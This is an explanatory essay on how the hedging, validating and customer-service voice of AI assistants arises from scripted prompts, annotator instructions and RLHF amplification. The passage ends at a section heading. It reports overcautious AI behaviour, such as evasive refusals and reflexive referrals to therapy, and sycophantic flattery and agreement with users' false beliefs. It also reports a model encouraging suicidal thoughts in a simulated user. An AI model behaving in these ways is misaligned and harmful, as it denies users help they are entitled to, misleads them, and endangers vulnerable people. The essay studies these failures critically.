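# Where the Hedging, Therapeutic Voice of AI Assistants Came From and How It Affects Users

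## What the voice consists of and how a chatbot is trained

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are programs that answer questions and carry out tasks in written conversation. Each runs on a large language model, a system that learned to produce text by processing an enormous amount of it. Unless someone asks for a particular style, most assistants write in a similar default voice. They qualify their claims (hedging), reassure the user (validation) and sound rather like a customer service desk (corporate tone). Each of these traits can arise at several stages of a model's development.

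On 3 March 2026 OpenAI released a ChatGPT model, GPT-5.3 Instant, partly to correct this voice in its predecessor, GPT-5.2 Instant. The release announcement, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), includes both models' replies to the question "why can't i find love in san francisco". GPT-5.2 Instant opened by telling the user "you're not broken, and it's not just you". It then listed features of the city that make dating hard, such as long working hours and the endless choice on dating apps. Next it named some habits the user might have, added that none of them made the user unlovable, and closed by asking for the user's age range and recent experiences.

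OpenAI called the opening line unnecessary and unhelpful, and said that the newer model goes straight to the answer. The newer reply does drop the line, but its own first sentence does much the same job. It notes that many people struggle with dating in San Francisco, "including smart, attractive, socially capable people", and that the cause is not usually something wrong with them. All the components of the voice appear in both replies:

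| Component | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging | "can feel transactional"; "it's often one of these" | "not usually"; "Some patterns people report"; "usually some mix of" |
| Validation | "you're not broken"; "None of those mean you're unlovable" | "You might not be the problem"; "Not a personal failure" |
| Corporate tone | "If you want, tell me", then a list of questions | "If you want a sharper take", then a list of questions |

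The corrected reply hedges more than the older one. GPT-5.2 Instant's reply states that San Francisco's gender imbalance is real, while GPT-5.3 Instant's mentions patterns that people report. The newer reply is arguably more flattering too. One passage says dating in the city is harder for "high-quality people", meaning thoughtful, emotionally deep and selective ones, and the next credits the user with wanting authenticity and depth.

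A single pair of replies is weak evidence about the two models. OpenAI picked it, and the newer model seems to have had information about the user that wasn't in the question, since its reply mentions an upcoming move to New York. Still, a journalist's test in TechRadar's *These 5 prompts really showed how ChatGPT 5.3 still has plenty of 'cringe'* found a similar difference. The journalist asked both models what to do about forgotten reusable grocery bags. GPT-5.2 Instant began by assuring the journalist that they were not a terrible person. GPT-5.3 Instant offered solutions somewhat sooner, but still said how easy it is to feel guilty.

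### What each component covers

A hedge is wording that weakens commitment to a claim. In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) drew on older work in linguistics to classify wording that weakens or strengthens a claim. Their "weakeners" include approximators such as "about" and "somewhat", which make a statement less precise, and plausibility shields such as "I think", which lower the speaker's commitment to it. Their "strengtheners" include boosters such as "undoubtedly" and factive verbs such as "know" and "realise". Factive verbs assume that what follows is true, so it sounds wrong to say that someone realises Madrid is the capital of France. Evidential markers refer to a source and can strengthen or weaken a claim. "According to Wikipedia" names the source, while "patterns people report", in the San Francisco reply, does not name one.

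This classification suits hedges on facts, where an answer is right or wrong and a hedge can match the chance of error well or badly. Hedges on contested values work differently. If a user asks whether it is wrong to eat meat, an assistant can avoid taking a position by presenting only the case for each side, even without words like "perhaps". *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study of how steadily models hold their positions, counts opposing arguments as hedging, along with caveats and statements of uncertainty.

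Hedges on risk concern what may happen if the user acts on the answer, and the most familiar is the advice to see a professional. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) examined 35,055 replies about mental health from 41 models and found this advice in 85% of them. The rate was 95% when the question seemed to come from a patient or caregiver, but still 66% when it seemed to come from a clinician asking about the same case.

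Validation is wording that affirms something about the user, such as a feeling, an action or the user as a person. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) includes examples of the first two from OpenAI's GPT-4o. When a user worried about people not texting back, the model validated the feeling by calling the anxiety completely understandable. Another user asked whether it was wrong to have hung bags of rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. GPT-4o validated the action, saying it was not wrong and praising the intention to clean up. A human commenter had answered that visitors to parks without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. "You're not broken" validates the person. An assistant can acknowledge a feeling with little risk of error, because the feeling exists whether or not the facts justify it. But approval of a person or an action can be mistaken, and mistaken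 approval of an action may harm other people.

Cheng and colleagues also measured how far models differ from people in these habits. On 3,027 open-ended requests for personal advice, eight models offered emotional validation in an average of 76% of replies, compared with 22% for human respondents. The models used indirect language, which includes hedging, in 87% of replies, compared with 20% for humans. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and Cheng and colleagues do not treat the human answers as the correct ones, but gaps this large strongly suggest that irritated users are not imagining the voice.

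Corporate tone is the polite, impersonal and self-protective manner of customer service and official statements. It includes stock apologies, offers of further help, and disclaimers, which are standing cautions that do not depend on the particular answer. Disclaimers are distinct from hedges on risk. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) counts "I am not qualified to give medical advice" as a disclaimer, but not a suggestion to consult a physician. *Curbside Chatbots* found disclaimers in only 11% of replies. Twenty-one of the 41 models included one in fewer than 2% of their replies, while Qwen 3.5 Plus, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, did so in 91%. This wide variation suggests that disclaimers depend on how each developer trains or instructs its models and are not an inevitable result of the technology.

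The components can also occur separately. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how 16 models decline requests, found no hedging in the refusals it coded. Some models softened their refusals in other ways, such as adding an explanatory preface or offering to help with something else.

### Stance and tone

Stance is what a reply asserts or endorses, and tone is how it is worded. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a user who insists that the earth is flat and says their peers have just humiliated them for believing it. An assistant might agree in order to soothe the user, lecture the user on physics and ignore the humiliation, or say plainly that the earth is round and express sympathy for the painful experience. The lecture and the sympathetic correction take the same stance in different tones.

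The components of the voice can affect a reply's tone, its stance, or both. Sympathy for a feeling mostly affects tone, but telling a stranger "you might not be the problem" makes a claim, usually one for which the model has little evidence. "I think" changes the stance if it expresses real doubt, but only the tone if it is there for politeness.

Researchers therefore draw the line between wording and content in different places. Cheng and colleagues treat emotional validation and indirect language as wording and the endorsement of actions as content, but count all three as social sycophancy, the excessive protection of a user's self-image. A later version of their framework, described in *Sweet Talkers* (2026), still measures validation and indirectness, along with the acceptance of a user's framing and moral judgement. Pulipaka and colleagues object that a test of this kind can penalise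 deserved sympathy and so push developers towards models that are accurate and cold. They score the two separately. Their objection has merit, because a comparison with human answers can show that models offer more sympathy than people do, but not that the sympathy in any given reply was misplaced.

Companies' own examples mix stance and tone as well. In another pair from OpenAI's announcement, a user asks for help with the trajectory of a very long archery shot. OpenAI presents the older reply, from GPT-5.2 Instant, as eventually answering the question after a long preamble about what it cannot do. But GPT-5.2 Instant also declined to make calculations for hitting a real target, while GPT-5.3 Instant asked for details such as the bow's draw weight (the force needed to draw it) and offered to build a detailed model. A user who preferred the newer reply may have liked its directness or just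 wanted the calculation.

### The steps of training

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a vast collection of text. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In an example from Lambert's (2025) textbook on the later training steps, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base received the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then continued with text about internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

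Hedging can enter at this stage because people hedge when they answer questions. Zhou and colleagues counted expressions of certainty and uncertainty in posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites whose text is part of a popular pretraining collection. "It could be" and "Maybe it's" occurred 436 times per million words in answers and 222 times in questions. "I'm sure" and "It must be" were more common in questions, with 280 occurrences per million words compared with 104 in answers. People often hedged out of politeness more than doubt, for example by writing "I think this should work for you" when giving an instruction. A model trained on such text may plausibly learn hedging as part of how answers are written, though this is an inference from one group of websites.

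Pretraining does not account for the whole voice. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compared models' writing with human texts of many genres, and *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) summarizes its finding that base models generally matched human styles better than models with later training. However, newer pretraining collections contain text that earlier chatbots wrote, so a new model can pick up an old assistant's manner before anyone trains it to be an assistant. The benchmark study gives this as part of the likely reason that an old base model, davinci-002, did so well. But the best performer overall was a much newer base model from the Llama 3.1 family, so the effect cannot be decisive.

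Developers next train the model to imitate written demonstrations of good replies, a step known as supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's demonstrations as ideal responses from humans or existing models. Both sources can pass on the voice, because human writers follow instructions about how an assistant should sound and existing models already sound like assistants. The model can easily learn stock phrases at this stage because supervised fine-tuning, according to RLHF Book's *Lecture 1*, often teaches a model to repeat specific sequences of words. If the demonstrations often open with an apology or close with an offer of help, the model will tend to do so too.

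In the next step, annotators paid by developers read two or more replies to the same message and record which they prefer. Lambert gives two example replies to someone who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One tells the person to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. The other says that this sounds really stressful, and suggests doing one practice run and choosing the one or two points that matter most. An annotator who prefers the second may be responding to its sympathy or to its more specific advice, and the recorded choice does not show which.

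Annotators cannot judge every reply during training, so developers use the annotators' choices to train a reward model (Anthropic calls it a preference model). This model scores replies by predicting which ones annotators would prefer, and it learns to favour the features that preferred replies shared. If annotators tend to prefer warm or cautious replies, warmth and caution will raise the score even when they don't help the user.

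The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. This stage and the collection of preferences are together called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Lambert lists signs that developers of early chat models had pushed the process too far: "As an AI language model", "Certainly!", uninformative hedging, over-apologising and flattery. He adds that it is still unclear which training errors produce each of these. Scores can also come from sources other than annotators' choices. OpenAI rewards correctness, safety and agreement with its written rules, and in an April 2025 update it added ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Rewards for safety could easily lead a model to hedge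 about risk, and users' ratings could easily lead it to validate users.

Written rules can act at more than one of these steps. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Updated Constitution for Claude* (2026), Anthropic uses its constitution, a document on how Claude should behave, to generate both example conversations and rankings of replies. A rule may also affect more than the behavior it describes. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) warn that a rigid rule to recommend professional help whenever emotions come up could teach a model to care more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. If they are right, a narrow rule about risk could spread corporate tone into unrelated conversations. They present no experiment to support this warning.

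Developers can also train a model's tone directly, which Lambert calls character training. He reports an experiment in which researchers trained versions of a small Llama model to be sarcastic, caring, casual, protective or poetic, then asked each where to buy steroids. Every version declined, each in its own style. The default voice is therefore partly a choice, since developers can change how a model's refusals sound without removing them.

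This order of steps best fits the chatbots of 2022 and 2023. In *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, Lambert and Timbers (2026) describe how large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning became central in 2025, and how developers in 2026 increasingly train many specialist models and then train a single model to learn from them. A model that learns from other models can pick up their manner as well as their skills.

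The last influence, the system prompt, comes after training. It is text that the company places before the user's first message. The company can use it to instruct the model to be brief, warm or cautious without changing the model itself, which makes it the quickest tool available. When the April 2025 update made ChatGPT too flattering, OpenAI changed the system prompt on a Sunday night to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. System prompts also make the voice harder to trace. Lambert points out that some notorious refusals of 2023, in which chatbots would not explain how to "kill" a computer process, reflected settings such as the system prompt as well as the training.

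## The first assistant prompts and the instructions given to annotators

About a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, researchers at Anthropic got a base model to behave like an assistant by showing it example conversations. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, put 14 invented conversations between people and an AI assistant, about 4,600 words in total, before each user's message. Two of the researchers wrote the conversations ad hoc. A base model continues the text it is given, so after 14 conversations in which an assistant answers politely, the most likely continuation is another polite answer.

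### The script behind Anthropic's early assistant

The script is online under the title jareddk, *HHH Prompt used for instilling helpful, honest behavior in language models*, where HHH stands for helpful, honest and harmless, Anthropic's three aims for an assistant. It opens by describing an AI that tries to be "helpful, polite, honest, sophisticated, emotionally aware, and humble-but-knowledgeable". The AI adds caveats when it isn't entirely sure of an answer, but it is also practical and doesn't let caution get too much in the way of being useful. So the specification included hedging, politeness and attention to feelings from the start, along with a limit on the hedging.

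The sample conversations show the same traits at work:

| Component | What the user asks about | The assistant's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge on facts | The June 1996 election in Bangladesh | "my memory is a bit hazy" |
| Hedge on values | Whether women should be housewives | "I'm not up for telling you what people 'should' do" |
| Hedge on risk | Whether to go to the emergency room | "you should always consult a doctor for this kind of thing" |
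| Validation | Annoyance at a friend's parenting | "That makes sense to me"; "That seems really important" |
| Corporate tone | A programming problem | "let me know if you have any questions" |

People wrote both sides of each conversation, so these hedges are part of the assistant's character and don't reflect any model's uncertainty. The writers could have looked up the election result, yet they had the assistant first suggest Google or Wikipedia. When the user insists, it names the winning party and its 146 of 300 seats, but it ends both statements with question marks and asks the user to double-check. In the programming example, it introduces its code with "I think this python code should do the trick", much like the polite "I think this should work for you" that Zhou and colleagues found on Stack Exchange.

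The conversation about parenting is the most therapeutic. The user is uncomfortable because a friend lets her child scream at people and grab things at social events. The assistant asks whether the user wants help with thoughts and feelings instead of solutions, and the user more or less agrees. It then restates what the user has said ("What I'm hearing you say is..."), suggests taking a deep breath and imagining a talk with the friend, and finishes by asking how the user feels now and whether anything is unresolved. A counsellor or life coach might do the same, and it suited this user, who had asked for help thinking the matter through. But a model given only 14 examples might well use the same manner with people who had asked for something else.

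Elsewhere in the script, the assistant combines a soft tone with a firm stance. When a parent is angry that their daughter called Thomas Jefferson terrible, the assistant asks to hear more and wonders whether the daughter was just being rebellious. But when the parent asks directly whether Jefferson had many slaves and treated them badly, it says that this is true. In the medical conversation, the assistant gives useful advice despite its disclaimer. It goes through a list of emergency symptoms with the user, guesses that three weeks of tingling in one hand is not an emergency, and suggests an urgent care appointment. It handles the question about housewives less well. When the user calls its replies frustrating and demands an answer, it apologises and reports the United Nations' position on women's rights.

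Askell and colleagues found that prompted models often avoided harmful behavior, even though none of the 14 conversations in the script shows the assistant refusing a dangerous request or resisting manipulation. The researchers attributed this to the "personality" that the script gave the model. The script's length mattered little. When paid workers compared replies from models given the full script with replies from models given a single sample conversation, they preferred the shorter version in 44% of comparisons on the second-largest model and 47% on the largest. That one conversation worked nearly as well suggests that the base model already had a similar character to draw on.

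A long script takes up space that the model could use for the user's text, so the researchers also built its effect into the model itself. They called the method context distillation. They recorded what the original model predicted when the script was in front of a text, then trained a new model to make the same predictions without the script. The training minimises

L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) ),

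where C is the script, X is some other text, p₀ gives the original model's predictions and p_θ the new model's. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far two sets of predictions differ and is zero when they match. Half of the texts X were ordinary pretraining material. The other half came from Stack Exchange, with the answers labelled as the assistant's.

The resulting model wrote the replies that Anthropic's annotators judged first. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), it was the only model available at the start of that project, and it produced the replies for about 86,000 comparisons. Annotators were therefore choosing between two replies from a model that had learned the script, so two people's quick idea of how an assistant talks limited the range of the first preference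 data. How much of their manner survived later rounds of training is unknown.

Askell and colleagues saw a danger in this approach. They wrote that imitating a humble, honest-seeming expert is not sufficient for honesty, which by their definition requires an assistant to be right 80% of the time when it expresses 80% confidence. But a script full of invented modesty teaches a model to imitate humility. Their test of honesty, which consisted of about 50 pairs of replies, had a similar flaw. It partly measured whether a model preferred expressions of humility, without considering whether the model's knowledge made that humility honest. The researchers acknowledged that this was a major weakness of the test.

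### Which human roles the assistant resembles

If one sample conversation is nearly enough, the base model must be filling in the rest of the character from people described in its training text. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, investigated which people these are. They used three models already trained as assistants: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They told each model to play 275 characters, from editor and consultant to ghost and pirate, and asked it 240 questions in each role. They then averaged the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while writing, for each role and for the model answering as itself.

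The roles differed most along a single dimension, which was nearly the same in all three models. Bards, ghosts and tricksters were at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at the other. The default assistant was almost at the extreme of the professional end. Lu and colleagues defined the "Assistant Axis" as the direction from the average of the role-played characters to the default assistant.

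To find out what this direction meant before assistant training, Lu and colleagues tested the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and of Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of the third model. They pushed the activations along the axis while the models completed sentences such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", with 400 completions for each opening and each strength of intervention. Pushing towards the assistant made the models describe supportive and professional jobs more often. The examples given are therapists and consultants in the paper, and consultants and coaches in Lu and colleagues' summary of it. Jobs with a religious or spiritual purpose became rarer, and the models more often described themselves as friendly, kind or helpful.

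The experiment supports the idea that a base model's nearest equivalent to an assistant is a professional helper, and that these helpers include therapists, but the evidence has limits. The researchers derived the axis from trained assistants and then looked for its meaning in base models, so the result shows what the two have in common, not that a base model would have arrived at this character unaided. Both base models also date from 2024, when the web already held plenty of text by chatbots. Finally, the experiment examined what the models said about their jobs and traits and did not measure how often they hedged or validated anyone.

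Lu and colleagues also ran simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, with other AI models playing the users. The models stayed close to the assistant end of the axis when helping with coding and writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations. In one of these, Llama 3.3 70B encouraged suicidal thoughts in a simulated user in distress. A trained assistant apparently resembles a therapist more in how it describes itself than in how steadily it handles a long emotional conversation. It may be closest to a consultant with a good manner, who can offer a sympathetic sentence before getting on with the task.

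The models' default assistants also differed. The traits closest to Llama's included patient, diplomatic and supportive, while Gemma's included calm and methodical, and Qwen's included pensive and educational. Only Llama's list sounds much like a description of a counsellor. Whatever the base models had in common, later training evidently allowed for different characters.

### What OpenAI told its annotators

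OpenAI relied less on a single script. To build InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, it started with its base model GPT-3 and requests that customers had submitted. Some customers had written their own characters for the model to play. OpenAI's published examples, which it described as fictional but realistic, include a "very friendly" assistant talking to someone who wants to cancel a subscription, and a chatbot named Marv that answers reluctantly and sarcastically. The annotators had to decide what a good reply was for all these kinds of requests.

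For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. A screening test required candidates to recognise sensitive text, meaning anything that could arouse strong negative feelings, and to rank replies much as the researchers did. The researchers also graded candidates' own replies to delicate requests on a seven-point scale, with six as a rough pass mark. Candidates then reported the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to spot sensitive material. OpenAI wanted people who could identify harmful text, but a test like this also selects for tact.

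The annotators wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 requests. To train the reward model, they ranked four to nine replies to each of about 33,000 requests. OpenAI then ran reinforcement learning on about 31,000 requests.

The demonstrations were short. For requests from customers, half of them ran to 39 tokens (words or pieces of words) or fewer, and for requests that the annotators had made up, half ran to 18 or fewer. This makes the demonstrations an unlikely source of long, hedged answers. The rankings are a better candidate. The reward model splits each ranking into pairs and, for each pair, training reduces the quantity

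−log σ( r(preferred reply) − r(other reply) ),

where r is the score and σ converts a difference in scores into a probability. As a result, the gap between two scores represents the log odds that an annotator will prefer one reply to the other. Suppose annotators chose the more hedged of two otherwise equal replies 60% of the time. The reward model would learn to give hedging a bonus of about 0.4, the natural logarithm of 60/40. Unless it also learned when doubt is appropriate, it would pay this bonus on easy questions too.

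#### How the instructions ranked the three aims

OpenAI asked its annotators to judge whether replies were helpful, truthful and harmless, but changed its priorities during the project. When annotators were producing training data, it told them to put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluation of the models, it told them that truthfulness and harmlessness mattered more for most tasks. They could still prefer a reply that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the subject was high-stakes. OpenAI listed loan applications, therapy, and medical or legal advice as examples of high-stakes subjects.

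InstructGPT therefore learned from people who put helpfulness first. The people who put caution first graded the model after the training data was collected, so it is hard to attribute the model's hedging to their safety-first ranking.

Several of the evaluation instructions concern tone and style. OpenAI told annotators to favor clear language, mark down long or rambling answers, and treat kindness and respect for other people as part of harmlessness. It also warned them against hedging when a question rests on a false premise. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the reply should reject the premise rather than say "It's not totally clear".

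OpenAI gave annotators a rule of thumb for borderline cases: choose the reply you would rather receive from a "customer assistant" who is trying to help you. Annotators also recorded whether each reply was appropriate for a customer assistant, and InstructGPT did better on this than GPT-3. This is about as close as a published document comes to asking for a customer service voice, but two details weaken the evidence. The published rule of thumb comes from the evaluation stage, and OpenAI introduced the rating as one of its checks for harmful output, alongside checks for sexual and violent content, so a blunt but decent reply could have passed.

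#### The suspicion about epistemic humility

Ouyang and colleagues noticed that their largest model could hedge too much. Given a simple question, it sometimes said that there was no one answer and listed several possibilities, even when the context made one answer fairly clear. They suspected this happened partly because they had told annotators to reward "epistemic humility", which means acknowledging the limits of one's knowledge. Annotators may therefore have tended to reward hedged replies, and the reward model may have picked up the tendency.

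The researchers suspected that the instruction about humility contributed to the model's hedging, but they did not test this. Later accounts of why chatbots hedge can make it sound like a finding. The researchers noticed the hedging while using the model and gave no count of how often it happened. A proper test would have two groups of annotators rank the same replies, with only one group given the instruction, and then compare models trained on each set of rankings. Without that test, other explanations remain possible. Annotators may like modest answers whatever their instructions say, and the hedging may also come from the human writing GPT-3 was trained on before any annotator was involved.

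The suspicion is still plausible, since the mechanism is simple and the researchers knew their own instructions. They also believed that over-hedging could drop dramatically if annotators deliberately looked for requests that triggered it and corrected the model's responses.

### Anthropic's annotators and the reward for evasion

Anthropic hired its annotators through Upwork and through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Early on, about 20 people produced some 80% of the data. Bai and colleagues say they mostly let these workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The basic instructions, published with the 2021 script, told workers to treat the AI like a friend or an expert and to choose the more helpful and honest of two replies. One suggested task was comforting a parent whose daughter had left for college.

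A longer page of instructions for the 2022 project was much more specific about tone. If a worker told the AI about a difficult personal situation, "helping might involve showing empathy and understanding". For practical requests, the AI should be concise and not prolong the conversation with irrelevant questions. It should always be polite and friendly, and on important or sensitive questions it should be "even more humble" and encourage the user to seek expert advice.

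In one of Anthropic's examples, a user with a cat has just got a dog and wants them to get along. Anthropic criticised a reply that called the pets cute and asked for a description, because it was friendly but didn't help. It approved of a reply that suggested introducing the animals slowly and seeing a vet, breeder or trainer if serious problems arose, and praised it for qualifying its advice "in an appropriately humble way". In another example, a user asks what a flight from Dallas to Atlanta costs. In the best reply, the AI says it has no current information, recommends a search engine, and then estimates a few hundred dollars. Anthropic considered a reply good but less helpful if the AI said only that it could not search the internet.

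These instructions are a more direct source for the default voice than anything OpenAI published about InstructGPT. They call for hedges, referrals to experts and empathy, with subtle limits on each. A worker has to judge when humility is appropriate and when friendliness becomes chatter. Anthropic's researchers and its workers agreed on which reply was better only about 63% of the time, so the preference data probably does not reflect all of the finer distinctions.

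#### How refusing became the winning reply

The instructions above concerned helpfulness. To make the model harmless, Anthropic used a separate red-teaming task, in which workers tried to provoke the AI into saying something harmful. At each turn they chose the more harmful of two replies, and the conversation continued from there. Anthropic then treated the other reply as the better one.

This arrangement favoured empty replies. Bai and colleagues point out that "I can't answer that" is probably enough for a very good harmlessness score, and that it is easier for a model to learn than helpfulness. A better reply might explain what was wrong with the request, or try to talk the person out of it. The researchers called a model that could do this a "hostage negotiator". But the workers kept steering conversations towards the worse reply, so the data contained no examples of skilful conversation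 after the first turn.

Many models from an earlier stage of the project gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive. Instead of answering, they told users to seek therapy or professional help whenever the users expressed "any level of displeasure at all". Bai and colleagues concluded that they had trained too hard for harmlessness and not hard enough for helpfulness. As evidence, they showed that the model's harmlessness scores had reached the extreme top of the range in the training data, while its helpfulness scores were still in the ordinary range. The therapeutic voice in this case therefore did not come from the instruction to show empathy.

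Training on a larger share of ordinary requests partly solved the problem, but traces remain in the published samples from the finished model. One reply to a user with depression recommended professional help twice, gave sensible advice about sleep and exercise, and ended with "I truly care about you and want to see you happy and healthy". When asked who the most beautiful person is, the model apologized and called itself "just an AI assistant with no opinion on subjective matters like beauty". When asked whether two men should be allowed to marry, it said it had no opinion, then gave the US legal position and the share of Americans in favor.

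Later in 2022, Anthropic introduced a method that replaces human judgements of harm with an AI's. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Constitutional AI* that the earlier assistant often refused to answer controversial questions. After an objectionable request, it could also give evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. They attributed this to the crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive responses to harmful inputs.

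Evasive replies were rewarded in the red-teaming task because Anthropic asked workers to pick the more harmful reply, and the other reply was treated as the better one. The workers had not said that they liked evasive replies. The design of the task may also explain why the evasion spread. In the red-teaming data, an objectionable message usually led to more objectionable messages, so a model could learn that refusing was the safe choice once a conversation had turned bad. Anthropic did not test this explanation or report how often the model got stuck giving evasive replies.

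Anthropic's explanation of evasion is nonetheless better supported than OpenAI's suspicion about hedging. Changing the mixture of training requests reduced the exaggerated replies, as one would expect if over-training for harmlessness had caused them. But the experiment was informal and did not isolate the effect of the workers' choices.

In the later project, Anthropic changed its instructions to the workers who compared its finished models, telling them to prefer the less evasive reply when two were equally harmless. The older assistant, trained to be both helpful and harmless, then scored only modestly better on harmlessness than a version trained only to be helpful. *Constitutional AI* attributes the small gap to this instruction. If that is correct, one added sentence removed much of the advantage that refusing had given a model in harmlessness scores.

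### Rules from other developers

Other developers gave narrower rules, some of which would have discouraged parts of the voice. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes how DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained an assistant called Sparrow. Before choosing between replies, annotators judged whether the answer needed outside knowledge, whether each reply was plausible, and whether the evidence supported it. In a separate task, they received a single rule and tried to make Sparrow break it in a reasonable conversation. One rule forbids Sparrow to assume anything about the user that the dialogue does not support.

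Under that rule, Sparrow could have sympathized with the person who couldn't find love in San Francisco, because the question conveys some distress. But validation such as "You're not broken" would probably have violated the rule, since nothing in the question shows whether it is true. Splitting good behavior into separate rules also makes the data easier to interpret, because when an annotator reports a broken rule, the developer knows what was wrong with the reply.

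Volunteers wrote the conversations in *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023), a public collection for training assistants, and their guidelines encouraged hedging on values. When writing as the assistant, contributors were not to offer opinions unless the user specifically requested them, or to select facts to lead the user to a conclusion. If a request was unclear and the reply might conflict with another reading of it, they were to ask the user to rephrase. Like Sparrow's rule, the guidelines prohibited unfounded assumptions. The guidelines also prohibited pasting in unedited text from other sources, and named ChatGPT in particular. By 2023, a project that wanted human writing evidently had to guard against contributors copying the voice of an existing assistant.

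Meta's default system prompt for its Llama models is much shorter than Anthropic's script and contains no sample conversations. It describes "a helpful, respectful and honest assistant" and instructs the model to give replies that are "socially unbiased and positive in nature". The model should explain what is wrong with a question that makes no sense, and should not give false information when it doesn't know the answer. The prompt contains no instruction to add caveats or express sympathy. The instruction to be positive is the most likely to encourage validation, because it applies to every reply, including replies to people with bad plans.

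The wording has stayed in use longer than the models of its time. *Alignment Backfire* (2026), a study of groups of AI agents in 16 languages, opened the instructions for its most heavily aligned agents with Meta's text. Those agents received it in English, whatever language they were working in.

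## What human raters prefer and how training amplifies it

Raters do not always choose the replies their instructions describe. OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to reward epistemic humility, but later studies found that raters tend to mark down replies that express doubt. A model's habits depend on what raters choose and how much training amplifies those choices.

### How a slight preference becomes a habit

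Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each reply a score r and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning.

During reinforcement learning, developers usually subtract from the score a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, because a model that chases the score alone can end up writing strange text that the reward model happens to like. Training maximises

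E[ r(x, y) ] − β · D_KL( π ‖ π_ref ),

where x is the user's message, y is the reply, π is the model in training and π_ref is the starting model. D_KL is the measure of difference that Anthropic used in context distillation, and β sets the price of drifting. This problem has an exact solution, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives as

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x).

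Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. The solution multiplies each reply's probability under the starting model by a factor that grows exponentially with the reply's score. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) used the same result to train models on preferences without building a separate reward model, so the amplification does not require one.

Suppose that raters compare two replies that differ only in that one validates the user, and that they prefer the validating one 55% of the time. The calculation then runs as follows:

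1. The validating reply scores higher by ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.20.
2. With β = 0.05, the odds of validation rise by a factor of exp(0.20/0.05), which is about 55 before rounding.
3. If the starting model validated users in 10% of its replies, the odds were 0.10/0.90 ≈ 0.11. They become about 6.1, so the trained model validates users in about 86% of its replies.

The value of β is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it:

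| β | Factor by which the odds rise | Share of replies that validate (10% at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 86% |
| 0.02 | about 23,000 | over 99.9% |

The example also assumes everything else is equal. If validation made replies longer or less direct, and raters disliked that more than they liked the validation, training would make validation less common. The formula describes the result of complete optimisation, which real training only approximates.

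Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what happens when scores vary within each group of replies. Let p be the share of the starting model's replies that have some trait. Then

new share − p = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z,

where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) among replies with and without the trait, and Z is the average over all replies. In the example above this comes to 0.76, the rise from 10% to 86%. If the starting model almost never shows a trait, p(1 − p) is close to zero and training has little to work on. Under weak optimisation, a trait spreads if replies that have it score higher on average. Under strong optimisation, the exponential gives so much weight to the highest scores that a few excellent replies with the trait can spread it even when replies with it score lower on average.

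Shapira and colleagues applied this to agreement with users' false beliefs. In their experiments, reward models often scored agreement above correction, and the gap changed the model's behavior in every configuration they tried. They also derived a penalty on agreeing replies, which is the smallest change to the reward that stops training from increasing such agreement.

Amplification explains how the habit grows, but not how it starts. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families, including base models, models after supervised fine-tuning and models after preference training. Base models largely lacked the habit of dropping an answer when the user objects, while every version with later training had it. Some of those versions had apparently been through only supervised fine-tuning,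 so written demonstrations may be enough to start the habit.

### How raters treat expressions of doubt

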